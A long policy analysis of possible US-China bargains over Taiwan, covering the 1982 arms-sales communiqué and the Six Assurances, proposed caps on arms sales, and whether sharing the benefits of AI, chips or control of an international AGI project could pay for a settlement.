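Scholars proposed trades over Taiwan before anyone linked them to AI. The most far-reaching proposal is *A U.S.-China Grand Bargain?* (2015) by the American political scientist Charles Glaser. He would have the United States end its commitment to defend Taiwan against Chinese attack. Since Washington has made no formal promise to fight, ending the commitment means announcing that it would not fight. In return, China would settle its maritime disputes in the South and East China Seas peacefully and accept a long-term American military role in East Asia.

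Glaser argues that the bargain would remove the most likely cause of war between the two countries and make China feel more secure. He admits that Taiwan would lose a great deal and that a China with large ambitions might only become bolder. He therefore proposes making the concession in exchange for China settling its other disputes. China should be willing to do this if it wanted only Taiwan and unwilling if it wanted to dominate the region, so Washington would learn something about Beijing's aims from its reply.

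That test works much less well if the United States is dominant. A weak China might accept the terms whatever its ambitions, because it had no better choice, so its acceptance would reveal little about them. Glaser's case also rests on China's growing strength, which was making Taiwan harder and more dangerous to defend. A United States that could defend the island easily would have much less reason to stop defending it. His bargain would come closer than the four clauses to what Beijing wants, but it depends on Washington needing a deal.

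Bonnie Glaser (a different Glaser), Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen want to keep the American deterrent and add assurances to it. *Taiwan and the True Sources of Deterrence* (2023) starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that a threat to shoot someone if he takes another step deters him only if he believes he won't be shot for standing still. If Beijing concludes that it is permanently losing Taiwan whatever it does, the threat of American intervention gives it less reason to hold back. The three writers therefore want Washington to avoid any impression that it is moving towards diplomatic relations or a new alliance with Taipei, and they ask Taipei and Beijing for assurances of their own.

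This fits the first and third clauses well, and it is more cautious than the grand bargain because nobody gives up the means to respond. But it offers Beijing less. It aims to persuade China that it can safely wait, which gives China a reason not to attack this year but does not settle the dispute. An American lead in AI would strengthen the threat but not the promise that China will be safe if it holds back.

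RAND's *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025) looks for a way for the two countries to coexist while competing, with each accepting the other's political legitimacy. On Taiwan, it recommends giving Beijing the strongest possible incentive to pursue unification gradually. This addresses the problem with a freeze more directly, because Beijing would keep its goal and only have to pursue it more slowly. But many people in Taiwan would see American encouragement of gradual unification as a slower way of losing.

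### Would Beijing ask for more?

Critics of all such proposals reply that Beijing would accept each concession and then demand another. Chatham House expects that if Washington holds back arms to protect the series of summits, Beijing may next ask for limits on cabinet visits to Taiwan or on the Taiwanese president's stopovers in the United States. It also argues that because nobody has defined "strategic stability", Beijing could later call any American act it dislikes a violation. Welch adds that China would use the word "oppose" to undermine Taiwan's confidence in American support, which would weaken the island before the next demands.

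Beijing's recent conduct gives this some support. The Straits Times' *China's Xi presses Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in stark call* describes how Beijing has reduced its displays of military force around Taiwan while doing more to isolate the island diplomatically, for example by pressing other countries to close their airspace to Lai. A guarantee that covered only force and declarations would leave Beijing free to continue isolating Taiwan in this way.

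The history only partly supports the critics, because Beijing has responded to an American concession by giving something as well as asking for more. Washington made by far its largest concession to Beijing when it switched recognition in January 1979. That month, Beijing stopped shelling Taiwan's outlying islands and began to speak of peaceful reunification instead of liberation. It also kept demanding an end to arms sales, and got the 1982 communiqué. But at the time China wanted American help against the Soviet Union and could not have invaded Taiwan anyway, so 1979 is weak evidence about what a stronger or more frightened China would do.

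The 2026 exchanges don't settle the argument either. For two years Xi kept asking Washington to say "oppose" and didn't get it, so refusing a concession does not end the demands. Washington can decide beforehand which clauses it would offer and what it wants for each. "Oppose" is easy to say but hard to take back without a quarrel, so it would be a poor concession to make in return for a pleasant summit.

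### What Taiwan would accept

Washington could sign all four clauses without Taiwan's signature, but Taiwan's voters could still undo the bargain. In May Lai said that "external forces" must not determine the island's future, though he also offered to engage with China on the basis of "parity and dignity". After Xi's September remarks, Taipei accused him of distorting the facts and said that only the Taiwanese people could decide, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan denounces Xi's comments to Trump as 'distortion of facts'* (2026). Beijing will talk only with those who accept that both sides of the strait belong to one China. Lai does not, so the negotiations that the fourth clause would protect are not taking place.

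Most Taiwanese want to keep the status quo for now, which is roughly what a guarantee would promise. National Chengchi University in Taipei has surveyed their views on independence and unification since 1994. In 2023 about 33 per cent wanted to keep the status quo indefinitely and 28 per cent wanted to keep it and decide later. Another 22 per cent wanted to keep it for now and move towards independence, and 4 per cent wanted independence as soon as possible. Support for unification, now or eventually, was about 7 per cent, down from roughly 20 per cent in 1994.

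Taiwan is therefore unlikely to declare independence soon. The Global Taiwan Institute finds no evidence that Lai plans to, and says that most of his party's voters oppose it. A formal change to the constitution would need the support of three-quarters of the legislators present and then of more than half of all eligible voters. But the same survey suggests that another generation of the status quo will not bring Taiwan closer to choosing unification.

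American pressure on Taipei has only partly worked. In December 2003 President George W. Bush, with China's premier beside him, publicly criticised President Chen Shui-bian for seeming willing to change the status quo. Chen had planned a referendum that Beijing saw as a step towards independence. He softened the questions but held the vote in March 2004, and it failed because turnout was too low. Washington has also limited its own pressure by promising Taipei, in one of Reagan's six assurances, not to push it to negotiate with Beijing. Trump appeared to dismiss the assurances in May, but a senior American diplomat told Congress in June that they still stand (Sim, 2026, *Trump supports Six Assurances*).

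Pressure could also backfire. In Brookings' *A view from Taiwan on Trump’s China visit*, Stephen Tan warned that a shift in Washington's posture might push Taiwan away. If Taiwan no longer trusted the United States, it might move towards Beijing or look for security in some other way, and either would upset the arrangement the guarantee was meant to preserve.

Taiwanese voters' caution about independence also depends partly on fear of a Chinese attack. The Duke University political scientist Emerson Niou has long used surveys to ask Taiwanese people what they would want under different conditions. Clear majorities have favoured independence if it would not lead to a Chinese attack, but support has dropped sharply if it would. A decisive American advantage in AI might persuade many voters that China could no longer attack, and the cautious majority in today's polls might shrink. Washington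 could try to preserve that caution by announcing that it would not protect Taiwan if it declared independence. Beijing would then be relying on a dominant United States to stand aside while China attacked a democracy that the United States could easily save.

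## Would Beijing believe a limit on arms sales to Taiwan?

Beijing could check a limit on arms sales by counting, which it could not do with most of the wording in a guarantee of the status quo. It has asked for such a limit since the two countries established relations in 1979. Washington promised one in the communiqué of August 17, 1982, but the two governments still disagree about whether it kept that promise, and a Chinese negotiator would begin with that disagreement.

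### The promise of 1982

In October 1981 Beijing demanded a fixed date for the end of American arms sales. President Reagan refused to set one, but he wanted better relations with China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, according to the Arms Control Association (2012). The compromise was a text of nine short paragraphs, which the Reagan Library (1982) has published. In the sixth, the United States made three undertakings:

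- It does not seek to carry out a long-term policy of selling arms to Taiwan.
- Its sales will not exceed, in quality or quantity, the level of the years since 1979.
- It intends to reduce its sales gradually, leading over time to "a final resolution".

Only the middle one is a firm commitment. The others describe what Washington seeks and intends, and none of the three contains a date or a number. Even the firm commitment is hard to apply because, as Kok and Firestein point out in *Threading the Needle*, a study for the EastWest Institute, it refers to a period of several years, so nobody could say exactly what the ceiling was. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Accord Clears Way for New Arms Sales to Taiwan* later put the ceiling at about $820 million a year. In the Arms Control Association's figures, government sales agreements stayed below $500 million in every year from 1980 to 1982.

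The sixth paragraph also opens with "Having in mind the foregoing statements of both sides". In one of those statements, Beijing called peaceful reunification its "fundamental policy". American officials say the opening words make American restraint depend on China's. Beijing treats the three undertakings as promises Washington owes it.

### What Reagan told Taipei and his own officials

On July 14, 1982, a month before the communiqué, James Lilley delivered a private message from Reagan to Taiwan's president, Chiang Ching-kuo. Lilley headed the American Institute in Taiwan, which serves as an unofficial embassy. Part of the message became known as the Six Assurances. In the version that Washington later allowed Taipei to publish, the United States:

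1. has not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales to Taiwan;
2. has not agreed to consult Beijing on those sales;
3. will not mediate between Taipei and Beijing;
4. has not agreed to revise the Taiwan Relations Act;
5. has not altered its position on sovereignty over Taiwan;
6. will not press Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing.

Four of the Six Assurances only state what Washington had or had not done by the summer of 1982. Read literally, they leave a later president free to do otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2020) compares three official wordings and shows that the tenses vary. One assurance refers to the future in the July cable, two in the version for Taipei, and three in testimony to the Senate. American officials have since treated all six as standing policy. If they are right, the second assurance is an obstacle to any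 new limit, because Washington would have to negotiate the limit with Beijing.

The July cable, which the American Institute in Taiwan has published, suggests the White House did not think it was giving up much. Lilley was to tell Chiang that the proposed ceiling would allow more sales to Taiwan than in the previous 18 months. The administration would also notify Congress before the end of August that it was extending joint production of the F-5E fighter. If China became significantly more hostile, that would "invalidate" any understanding with Beijing.

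On the day of the communiqué, Reagan called it "mutually satisfactory" in a public statement held by the Reagan Library. The same day, he signed a secret memorandum telling his secretaries of state and defense that any reduction in sales was "conditioned absolutely" on China's continued commitment to a peaceful solution. The Global Taiwan Institute's *Reagan's Memo and its Prequel on Arms Sales to Taiwan* quotes a further instruction to maintain Taiwan's defensive strength relative to China's in both quantity and quality. Lilley later recorded an aide's account that Reagan disliked the communiqué and felt it had reached him at the last minute.

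Reagan's private memorandum goes further than the communiqué. The communiqué refers to China's *policy* of seeking a peaceful resolution, while the memorandum ties arms sales to the *threat* from China, which depends on China's military capabilities as well as its intentions. If China kept its peaceful policy but grew rich and modernised its forces, it would meet the communiqué's condition but not Reagan's. China's forces were very likely to improve over the following decades, so sales were likely to rise under his instructions.

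Beijing could have guessed some of this, because on the day of the communiqué a State Department official, John Holdridge, told the Senate that American restraint depended on Chinese conduct. But Washington did not declassify the memorandum until August 2019, shortly after Beijing had called a sale of F-16V fighters a violation of the communiqué.

### What the United States sold afterwards

Readers can check the promise against the Arms Control Association's arms sales figures. The table gives yearly averages in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. Agreements are contracts between the two sides' authorities, and deliveries may follow years later. Commercial deliveries are weapons that American companies sold directly, under licence.

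| Fiscal years | Government agreements | Government deliveries | Commercial deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–82 | 429 | 323 | 67 |
| 1983–85 | 670 | 338 | 70 |
| 1986–92 | 498 | 457 | 161 |
| 1993 | 5,370 | 815 | 346 |
| 1994–2000 | 378 | 1,433 | 111 |
| 2001–07 | 198 | 1,055 | 62 |

The value of arms sales agreements was higher in each of the three years after the communiqué than in any of the three years before it. It fell by about a third between 1985 and 1992. Since American prices rose by more than a third over the 1980s, the average for 1986–92 was lower in real terms than the average for 1980–82. By this measure, Washington reduced its sales for a while. But total deliveries rose by more than half between the same two periods, and rose somewhat even after adjusting for inflation.

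Some of the reduction came from how officials counted the sales. From the early 1980s until 2001, Washington used yearly talks with Taipei to decide what to sell, and officials kept a total called the "bucket". According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department's calculations showed this total falling every year. The Global Taiwan Institute calls the buckets contrived. But people in the defence industry complained that Washington was refusing Taiwan submarines and other items in deference to Beijing, so the communiqué may have had some effect.

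The largest break came in September 1992, when President George H. W. Bush, two months before he stood for reelection, announced that he would sell Taiwan up to 150 F-16 fighters. He made the announcement at the factory in Fort Worth, Texas, that built them. Agreements in the fiscal year that began the next month came to $5.37 billion, more than seven times the highest earlier figure in the series. The sale also broke the limit on quality, at least as Beijing read it, since in early 1982 Reagan had refused to sell Taiwan any fighter more advanced than the F-5E. American officials replied that China was buying modern Su-27 fighters from Russia and that Taiwan's own aircraft were wearing out. Both points were true, but the place and date of the announcement suggest that Texan jobs also mattered.

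Presidents notified Congress of more than $15 billion in major arms sales to Taiwan between 1990 and 2000 (Congressional Research Service, 2001). Agreements fell almost to nothing in the middle of the next decade because the opposition majority in Taiwan's legislature would not pay for weapons that President George W. Bush had approved in 2001. Sales then came in large batches, worth $6.5 billion in 2008, $6.4 billion in 2010 and $5.9 billion in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service.

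### A broken promise or a failed condition?

Beijing argues that four decades of sales amount to a long-term policy, that the sales have exceeded the old level in both quality and quantity, and that no final resolution is in sight. As early as August 1986, after the Reagan administration proposed to sell Taiwan $260 million of anti-submarine equipment, Beijing demanded that Washington "strictly" honour the communiqué, according to UPI's *China Demands U.S. Heed Pact on Taiwan Arms* (1986). In 2022 China Daily put total sales since 1979 at more than $70 billion and concluded that the United States was "not a country of its word".

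Washington replies that the communiqué was a statement of intent, with no legal force, and that China did not meet its condition. Kok and Firestein list the evidence American officials give, often only in private. China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, passed the Anti-Secession Law in 2005, and built up a large force of ballistic missiles opposite the island.

China's missiles are a good explanation for American sales since the late 1990s, but a much poorer one for the F-16s, because the missile tests were still three years away and most of the build-up had yet to happen. They don't explain the rise in agreements from 1983 to 1985 at all. Some officials also cite China's refusal to renounce force, but China had not renounced force in 1982 either. Beijing complains as though the communiqué had bound only Washington, but China's peaceful policy was the stated background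 to the American undertakings.

Kok and Firestein conclude that each side has at times failed to comply with the communiqué and that it is "effectively defunct". The two governments had never agreed on how to judge whether China was still pursuing a peaceful policy, so Washington judged for itself. Beijing therefore could not tell whether Washington was responding to Chinese missiles or had decided to ignore the deal.

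### The packages of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 President Trump authorised $11 billion in arms for Taiwan, the largest package until then. Lawmakers approved another, worth $14 billion, in January 2026. This second package includes interceptor missiles for air defence, a radar system and an automated command system. The sale could not go ahead until Trump formally sent it to Congress, and he held it back.

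Trump said he discussed the sales with Xi "in great detail" in May. He told Fox News that the $14 billion package was a "very good negotiating chip" and that he was holding it "in abeyance", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump calls $14 billion Taiwan arms deal a 'negotiating chip' with China*. Analysts told the Associated Press that these talks might violate the second of the Six Assurances. They probably did not violate its literal wording, which says that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing but does not forbid it to do so. But Taipei had relied for four decades on the broader reading, that Washington would not consult Beijing.

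Predictions that Trump would soon release the package proved wrong. In August Michael McCaul, a senior Republican in the House, expected him to send it to Congress soon, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026). In September four Republicans urged the administration to act before Xi's visit to Washington, but it did not. After the visit Ambassador Perdue said that the two presidents were still discussing future sales and that Trump had once asked whether Xi would like to buy American weapons himself, according to Finley's *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan* (2026).

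Analysts in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) thought Trump might delay the sale until after the two further meetings with Xi due by the end of the year. Officials in Taipei said it might slip into 2027, according to CNA's *Taiwan sees continued US arms sale support after midterm election*. In mid-November the package had still not been approved, and the last meeting was due in Florida in December. Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, said the timing was "very much up to" Trump and that approval might come in smaller parcels (NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump*).

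The delay is good evidence that the sales are negotiable. Congress can block a sale but cannot make a president propose one. Democrats had just won both houses, but Chen did not expect that to change the timing. Beijing had tried to bargain over Taiwan's weapons before. In 1998, according to a magazine report that the Congressional Research Service cites, it asked President Clinton to deny Taiwan missile-defence technology and offered in return not to supply missiles to Iran. The two sides reached no agreement. In 2026 Beijing got months of delay without publicly conceding anything for it. If each planned meeting with Trump brings more delay, Beijing has less reason to make concessions for a formal limit.

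But Beijing can also see how easily Trump could end the delay. He approved a record package and, five months later, was holding back a larger one. He has signed nothing, so he or his successor could release it quickly without breaking a promise. In 2008, members of Congress suspected that President George W. Bush had frozen sales, but that October he notified Congress of $6.5 billion worth in a single day. Ronan Fu, a researcher at Taiwan's Academia Sinica, expects the present delay to end similarly, with the sales perhaps split into separate blocks but the total roughly unchanged. The delay is still useful to Beijing, since Taiwan cannot defend itself with interceptors it has not received. For anything more lasting, Beijing would want written terms that are clearer than those of 1982.

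### A ceiling that both sides could check

Kok and Firestein put the communiqué's vague ceiling at $941 million a year in 2012 dollars, the inflation-adjusted peak of U.S. arms supplies to Taiwan between 1979 and 1982. Under their proposal, Washington would keep deliveries below that level. China would move one of its five brigades of short-range missiles opposite Taiwan out of range and dismantle the brigade's launchers, depots, and road and rail facilities, because the missiles are mobile and could otherwise be brought back. Each government would act voluntarily and could reverse its step.

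Even after adjusting for inflation, the 2025 and 2026 packages together would use up about 18 years of this cap. Such a tight cap may still offer Beijing too little. Ma Zhengang, a former Chinese ambassador, praised the study but objected that its proposals would delay the "ultimate resolution" of the issue. Beijing's position is that there should be no arms sales at all, and accepting a cap would mean accepting the sales it allows.

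The two sides would also have to decide what to count. American law requires the president to notify Congress of large arms sales, and the public notices name the weapons and estimate their cost. Beijing reads these notices, and in 1986 it protested a sale four days after its announcement. Chinese journalists also use American totals. *US Reports $44.8 Billion in Taiwan Arms Sales over 20 Years* (Yui 2013), for example, uses a count by the Congressional Research Service.

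Kok and Firestein prefer to count deliveries, because some announced sales never happen. But deliveries can come years after agreements, which peaked in 1993, the year of the F-16 contract, while deliveries peaked in 1997 and 1999. Under a cap on deliveries, a president could sign contracts that would not break the cap until he had left office. It would probably be better to cap notified sales and publish deliveries as a check. The cap could apply to an average over perhaps five years, so that one large purchase did not break it. Washington used to report to a United Nations register the types of weapons it delivered to Taiwan. It stopped after 2006, when a group of experts recommended that the register cover only transfers to member states, but it could publish the same information itself.

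A ceiling by value is weak because a billion dollars can buy either a few missile batteries or thousands of drones. A ceiling by type would be easier to check. Washington might agree not to sell missiles above a certain range, or to sell no more than a fixed number of launchers. Beijing could check compliance against the notices and use satellites to count at least the larger systems. But a list of types goes out of date as new weapons appear, and one written in 1982 would have covered fighters in detail but left out drones.

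To avoid repeating the old dispute, the agreement would also have to state in advance how the ceiling changes when China's forces change. Missile brigades are a poorer measure than they used to be, because China now has more missiles that can reach Taiwan from far inland. Large landing ships may be a better one, since an invasion needs them and they are hard to hide in port. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has 100 such ships and the ceiling starts at $3 billion a year. The ceiling rises by $300 million for every ten ships China adds and falls by the same amount for every ten it retires. If China built up to 120 ships, the United States could sell $3.6 billion a year without breaking the agreement.

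A formula like this would also give Beijing a clearer way than the communiqué did to reduce the sales by its own actions. It would not cover everything, since a blockade, for example, needs few landing ships. Washington would therefore want to count other forces too, and each addition would give the two governments another number to argue about.

### What would escape the ceiling

Joint production is the oldest way around a limit on finished weapons. The extension of the F-5E production line in 1982 was one example. In the same decade, American companies helped Taiwan develop its own fighter, the Ching-kuo, because Washington would not sell it a new one. Taiwan's requests for the 1999 talks included American destroyers "or technology", and submarines with help that might have allowed Taiwan to assemble them. A ceiling on arms sales could include contracts for technology and parts, and it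 should include commercial sales, whose yearly average more than doubled in the late 1980s. Engineers' advice would be harder to include because it is harder to price.

A limit on arms sales would do little to restrict training and planning. After the tensions of 1996, the Pentagon quietly expanded its contacts with Taiwan's military to include strategy and plans for resisting an invasion. American specialists called this "software", to distinguish it from equipment. It may have helped Taiwan as much as some of the hardware did, but it cost so little that it would barely count toward a ceiling on the value of sales.

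Computer software could become the largest gap in a limit on arms sales if the United States gained the lead in AI that the proposals assume. Suppose Washington sold Taiwan an automated command system within the ceiling and later sent an update that let it track ten times as many targets. The update could be free and would add no new weapon to the island, and satellites could not detect it. To enforce a ban on such updates, inspectors would need access to Taiwan's military networks, which Taipei would almost certainly refuse. China could use the same loophole, because better software for its missiles and drones would not appear in a count of ships.

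Intelligence sharing would also fall outside the limit, and Washington would have good reason to insist on keeping it there. In the July 1982 cable, before agreeing to limit arms sales, Reagan's officials promised Chiang regular briefings on Chinese deployments. Under a new agreement, Taipei would need the same briefings to know whether China was keeping its side.

Beijing could therefore check a ceiling on aircraft, ships and missile batteries, but not a general promise to give Taiwan less military help. A ceiling would still have some value, because Beijing objects to public sales partly as a challenge to its sovereignty, and because intelligence cannot replace the interceptors Taiwan fires. But the better the United States can defend Taiwan with its own forces, the less Taiwan's own weapons matter. A dominant United States would give up little by keeping such a promise, which makes the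 promise easier to believe but also means it would do little to improve China's position.

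## Could a share of AI's benefits pay for a settlement?

A limit on arms sales would do little for China, so Washington would probably have to add something. Aschenbrenner would add a share of the benefits of superintelligence. This would be a *side payment*, something of value given on another matter to make a settlement acceptable. It would help only if Beijing expected to keep receiving it and was willing to accept compensation over Taiwan at all.

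### What Washington could share

Most research on sharing AI's benefits is about poor countries. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) group what could be shared into the inputs for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. They discuss rivals only briefly, suggesting that an extremely dominant United States might share some benefits with competitors, on conditions, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They expect such programmes to be riskier and politically harder than other benefit-sharing programmes.

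The table applies these categories to China and adds scientific results and a say in governance. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run a copy.

| Benefit | Worth to Beijing | How easily Washington could withdraw it | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money or company shares | Modest, unless AI makes America vastly richer | Easily, except for cash already paid | Small |
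| Scientific and medical results | Large, but China might get many of them anyway | Only by withholding new ones | Small outside fields with military uses |
| Access to models run in the US | Large if Chinese models are far behind | Within minutes | Small while Washington monitors use |
| Chips | Large, because China could build its own systems | Only by stopping new sales and support | Substantial |
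| Model weights | Very large | Not at all, once China has a copy | Ends the lead over that model |
| A say in governance | Small without a veto, very large with one | A vote is easy to ignore, a physical veto is not | Large if it includes a veto |

China is too big for ordinary sums of money to matter much. The United Nations asks rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, and Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 donors exceeded that target in 2023. If the United States met the target and sent all the money to China, the payment would be a little over $200 billion a year, or about 1 per cent of China's economy. Congress would have to approve this payment to a rival every year. Shares in American AI companies would grow with the industry and might eventually be worth far more, but Washington could freeze them, as Western governments froze roughly $300 billion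 of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022.

Access to American models would be a real concession, since in January 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic excluded China from their services. But Chinese ministries could hardly send sensitive questions to servers in the United States. Factories and hospitals could use the models more freely, and would come to rely on them. Dennis and colleagues warn that suddenly withdrawing such benefits from a country that has planned around them can leave it more vulnerable than before.

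Washington can safely give money and access because it can cut them off later. China would hold any chips and model weights it received, so those benefits would last, but it could also use them for its army or a rival AI programme. The survey also cites models of AI competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap enough to tempt the laggard into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

This trade-off is weaker for medical results, because a cure can't be withdrawn once it is published and does little for an army. But American companies would probably sell the cure in China anyway, so Beijing would have little reason to make concessions for it.

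Washington could also release the weights of older models, say two years behind its best. Today those would be worth almost nothing to China, because Chinese models trail by only four to nine months. If the United States had the enormous lead that the proposals assume, a two-year-old model might be very valuable to China, but also dangerous to release.

### The nuclear bargain

Advocates of sharing AI's benefits often cite nuclear technology as a precedent. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, Eisenhower proposed that governments give nuclear material to an international agency, which would put it to peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 but never held much material. The United States gave most of its help directly, supplying research reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised not to use them for weapons.

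The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this into a general exchange. States without the bomb agreed not to acquire one and to accept inspections. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Like the 1982 communiqué on arms sales, the article sets no quantities or dates.

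Suppliers delivered a lot at first, then became more careful. In 1974 India, which had not signed the treaty, tested a nuclear device. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water. The main exporters responded by forming a group to restrict sensitive sales. In 1978 Congress barred nuclear exports to any country without the bomb unless it opened all its nuclear sites to inspection.

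That law affected a 1963 agreement in which Washington had promised to fuel India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. American deliveries stopped within a few years, and France took over in 1982. Washington had changed its own law and then stopped honouring the agreement, though this did not violate Article IV, which did not cover India. India lost the fuel but kept the reactor and the knowledge that had helped it build a bomb.

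The bargain worked best with countries that had no serious weapons programme or that relied on American protection. Taiwan, which depended on Washington for arms and reactor fuel, worked secretly towards a bomb until Washington made it stop in 1988.

A rival great power has much less reason to accept such terms, and China has already seen a nuclear-sharing deal fail. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised to give China a sample atomic bomb, but it broke the promise in June 1959 and withdrew its experts the next year. Chinese engineers named their bomb project 596, after the year and month of the refusal, and tested the weapon in 1964. From Beijing's point of view, the foreign supplier was unreliable and China succeeded by relying on itself.

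### What happened to the chip trade

Chip sales to China by Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI processors, provide recent evidence about both governments. The United States began restricting these sales in 2022, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. In April 2025 Washington required licences for the H20 too. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). By August Washington was granting licences in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue.

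In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. Rules issued in January limited Nvidia's shipments to China to half the quantity it sold to American customers, and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing and a 25 per cent tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in other countries. In November 2026 BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, issued a rule restricting this. Anyone supplying a data centre will need a licence if they know it gives a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 H200s. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them this way, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access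 to Advanced Computing* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its controls.

So in about 20 months Washington tightened its policy, loosened it twice and tightened it again. It broke no treaty, but every change came from the executive branch with little warning, and a country could not plan an AI industry around such a policy. The reason for the most generous change would not have reassured Beijing either. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials had apparently concluded that selling China older chips could slow its drive for technological independence.

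Beijing responded by limiting its own purchases. In 2025 it urged companies to avoid the H20. It also issued guidance against foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres, and projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any they had installed, according to Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers*. In January 2026 it asked some companies to halt H200 orders. CNA's *China asks tech firms to halt orders for Nvidia's H200 chips* quotes a spokesman for China's embassy in Washington as saying that the country was committed to basing its development "on its own strengths".

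By May, Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. The companies held back from buying after guidance from Beijing, which reportedly worried that chips routed through American territory might contain hidden vulnerabilities (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). In November, about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia then announced it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. By December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese alternatives (Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026)).

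China did not refuse all American chips. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended in October, and in September Beijing signalled it might approve purchases of another Nvidia model, according to *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). Chinese officials see American chips as a stopgap until domestic makers catch up, and they have considered requiring companies that buy H200s to buy Chinese chips too (The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*).

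Beijing seems willing to take American technology that helps it catch up, but not to rely on it for long. That makes an offer of access to models run in the United States less likely to appeal, since it would create more dependence than chips do. But the evidence is limited, because many governments protect their own industries, and China could be choosy when its own chips were good enough for much of the work. If it fell far behind, it would lose more by refusing American technology.

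### Proposals that share power

If Beijing will not rely on benefits that Washington can withdraw, Washington could offer it some control over the technology itself. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint project, set up by treaty, that would give otherwise sidelined states influence over how AI develops as well as a share of its benefits. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do.) *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes shared AI resources mainly as an incentive for states that are not at the forefront of the technology, but China is close enough to the forefront to want more than shared resources.

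The most concrete plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the research group Forethought presents as unfinished work. The United States and eight allies would found a single project to build AGI, and members would stop training frontier models elsewhere. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights and have a kill switch for the data centres, in case the United States tried to take over. Taiwan would not be a founder, a small concession on its status meant to make China more likely to join, although both could apply for ordinary membership.

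The plan would give China little power and no kill switch. Votes would depend on equity, of which the United States would hold 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that stop training frontier models, half of it divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, China would receive about 0.9 per cent. It could buy more, but only 23 per cent would be for sale. Major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders would hold 67 per cent between them, so they could outvote everyone else.

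These safeguards protect Canada or Japan from the United States much better than they protect China. Countries that cooperate would also get a commitment that nobody in the project would use AI to violate their sovereignty, but Beijing and Washington would disagree about whether the commitment covered Taiwan.

China would have real protection only if the founders let it block decisions or shut the data centres down, and with that power it would no longer face a dominant United States. Forethought itself presumes that Washington would not accept China as a founder. Putting money or computing power in escrow would give away less, but China's protection would then depend on the third party holding them.

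### Does Taiwan have a price?

Even a reliable payment might be the wrong kind of offer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that states can usually find a deal that both prefer to fighting, because war destroys things they could have shared. Even if they cannot divide the disputed object, one state can keep it and compensate the other with something else. Governments used to do this with land, as when France sold Louisiana in 1803 and Russia sold Alaska in 1867.

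In the earlier example of a guarantee of the status quo, which used invented numbers, Beijing valued waiting at 5.8 and a permanent freeze at 3, so it refused the freeze. A share of AI's benefits worth 2.8 would close the gap. If Beijing thought there was only an even chance that the benefits would keep coming, the share would have to be worth 5.6. But once Beijing accepted that the United States was dominant, it valued having no deal at only 1.5, so it preferred the freeze even without a payment. The payment therefore matters most when the United States is not dominant, or when Beijing does not believe that it is.

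The calculation assumes that Beijing can compare the value of Taiwan with the value of income. Fearon accepted that domestic politics can make an issue impossible to divide in practice. Stacie Goddard, another political scientist, argues that leaders make issues indivisible by the way they justify their claims. If the Communist Party accepted money for an island it has long called inalienable, its critics could accuse it of selling the country, and higher incomes would not disprove the charge.

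Payments can even make a compromise harder to accept. In surveys that Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues published in 2007, Israeli settlers and Palestinians judged hypothetical peace deals that required them to give up something many of them held sacred. Among those who held it sacred, adding money to the deal increased anger and support for violence, while a painful symbolic concession by the other side reduced both. The respondents were not governments, and Beijing has more control over how its public hears about a deal. Still, the result suggests that an American statement against independence might do more to win acceptance than a large payment, and that a visible payment for Taiwan could make a deal harder to accept.

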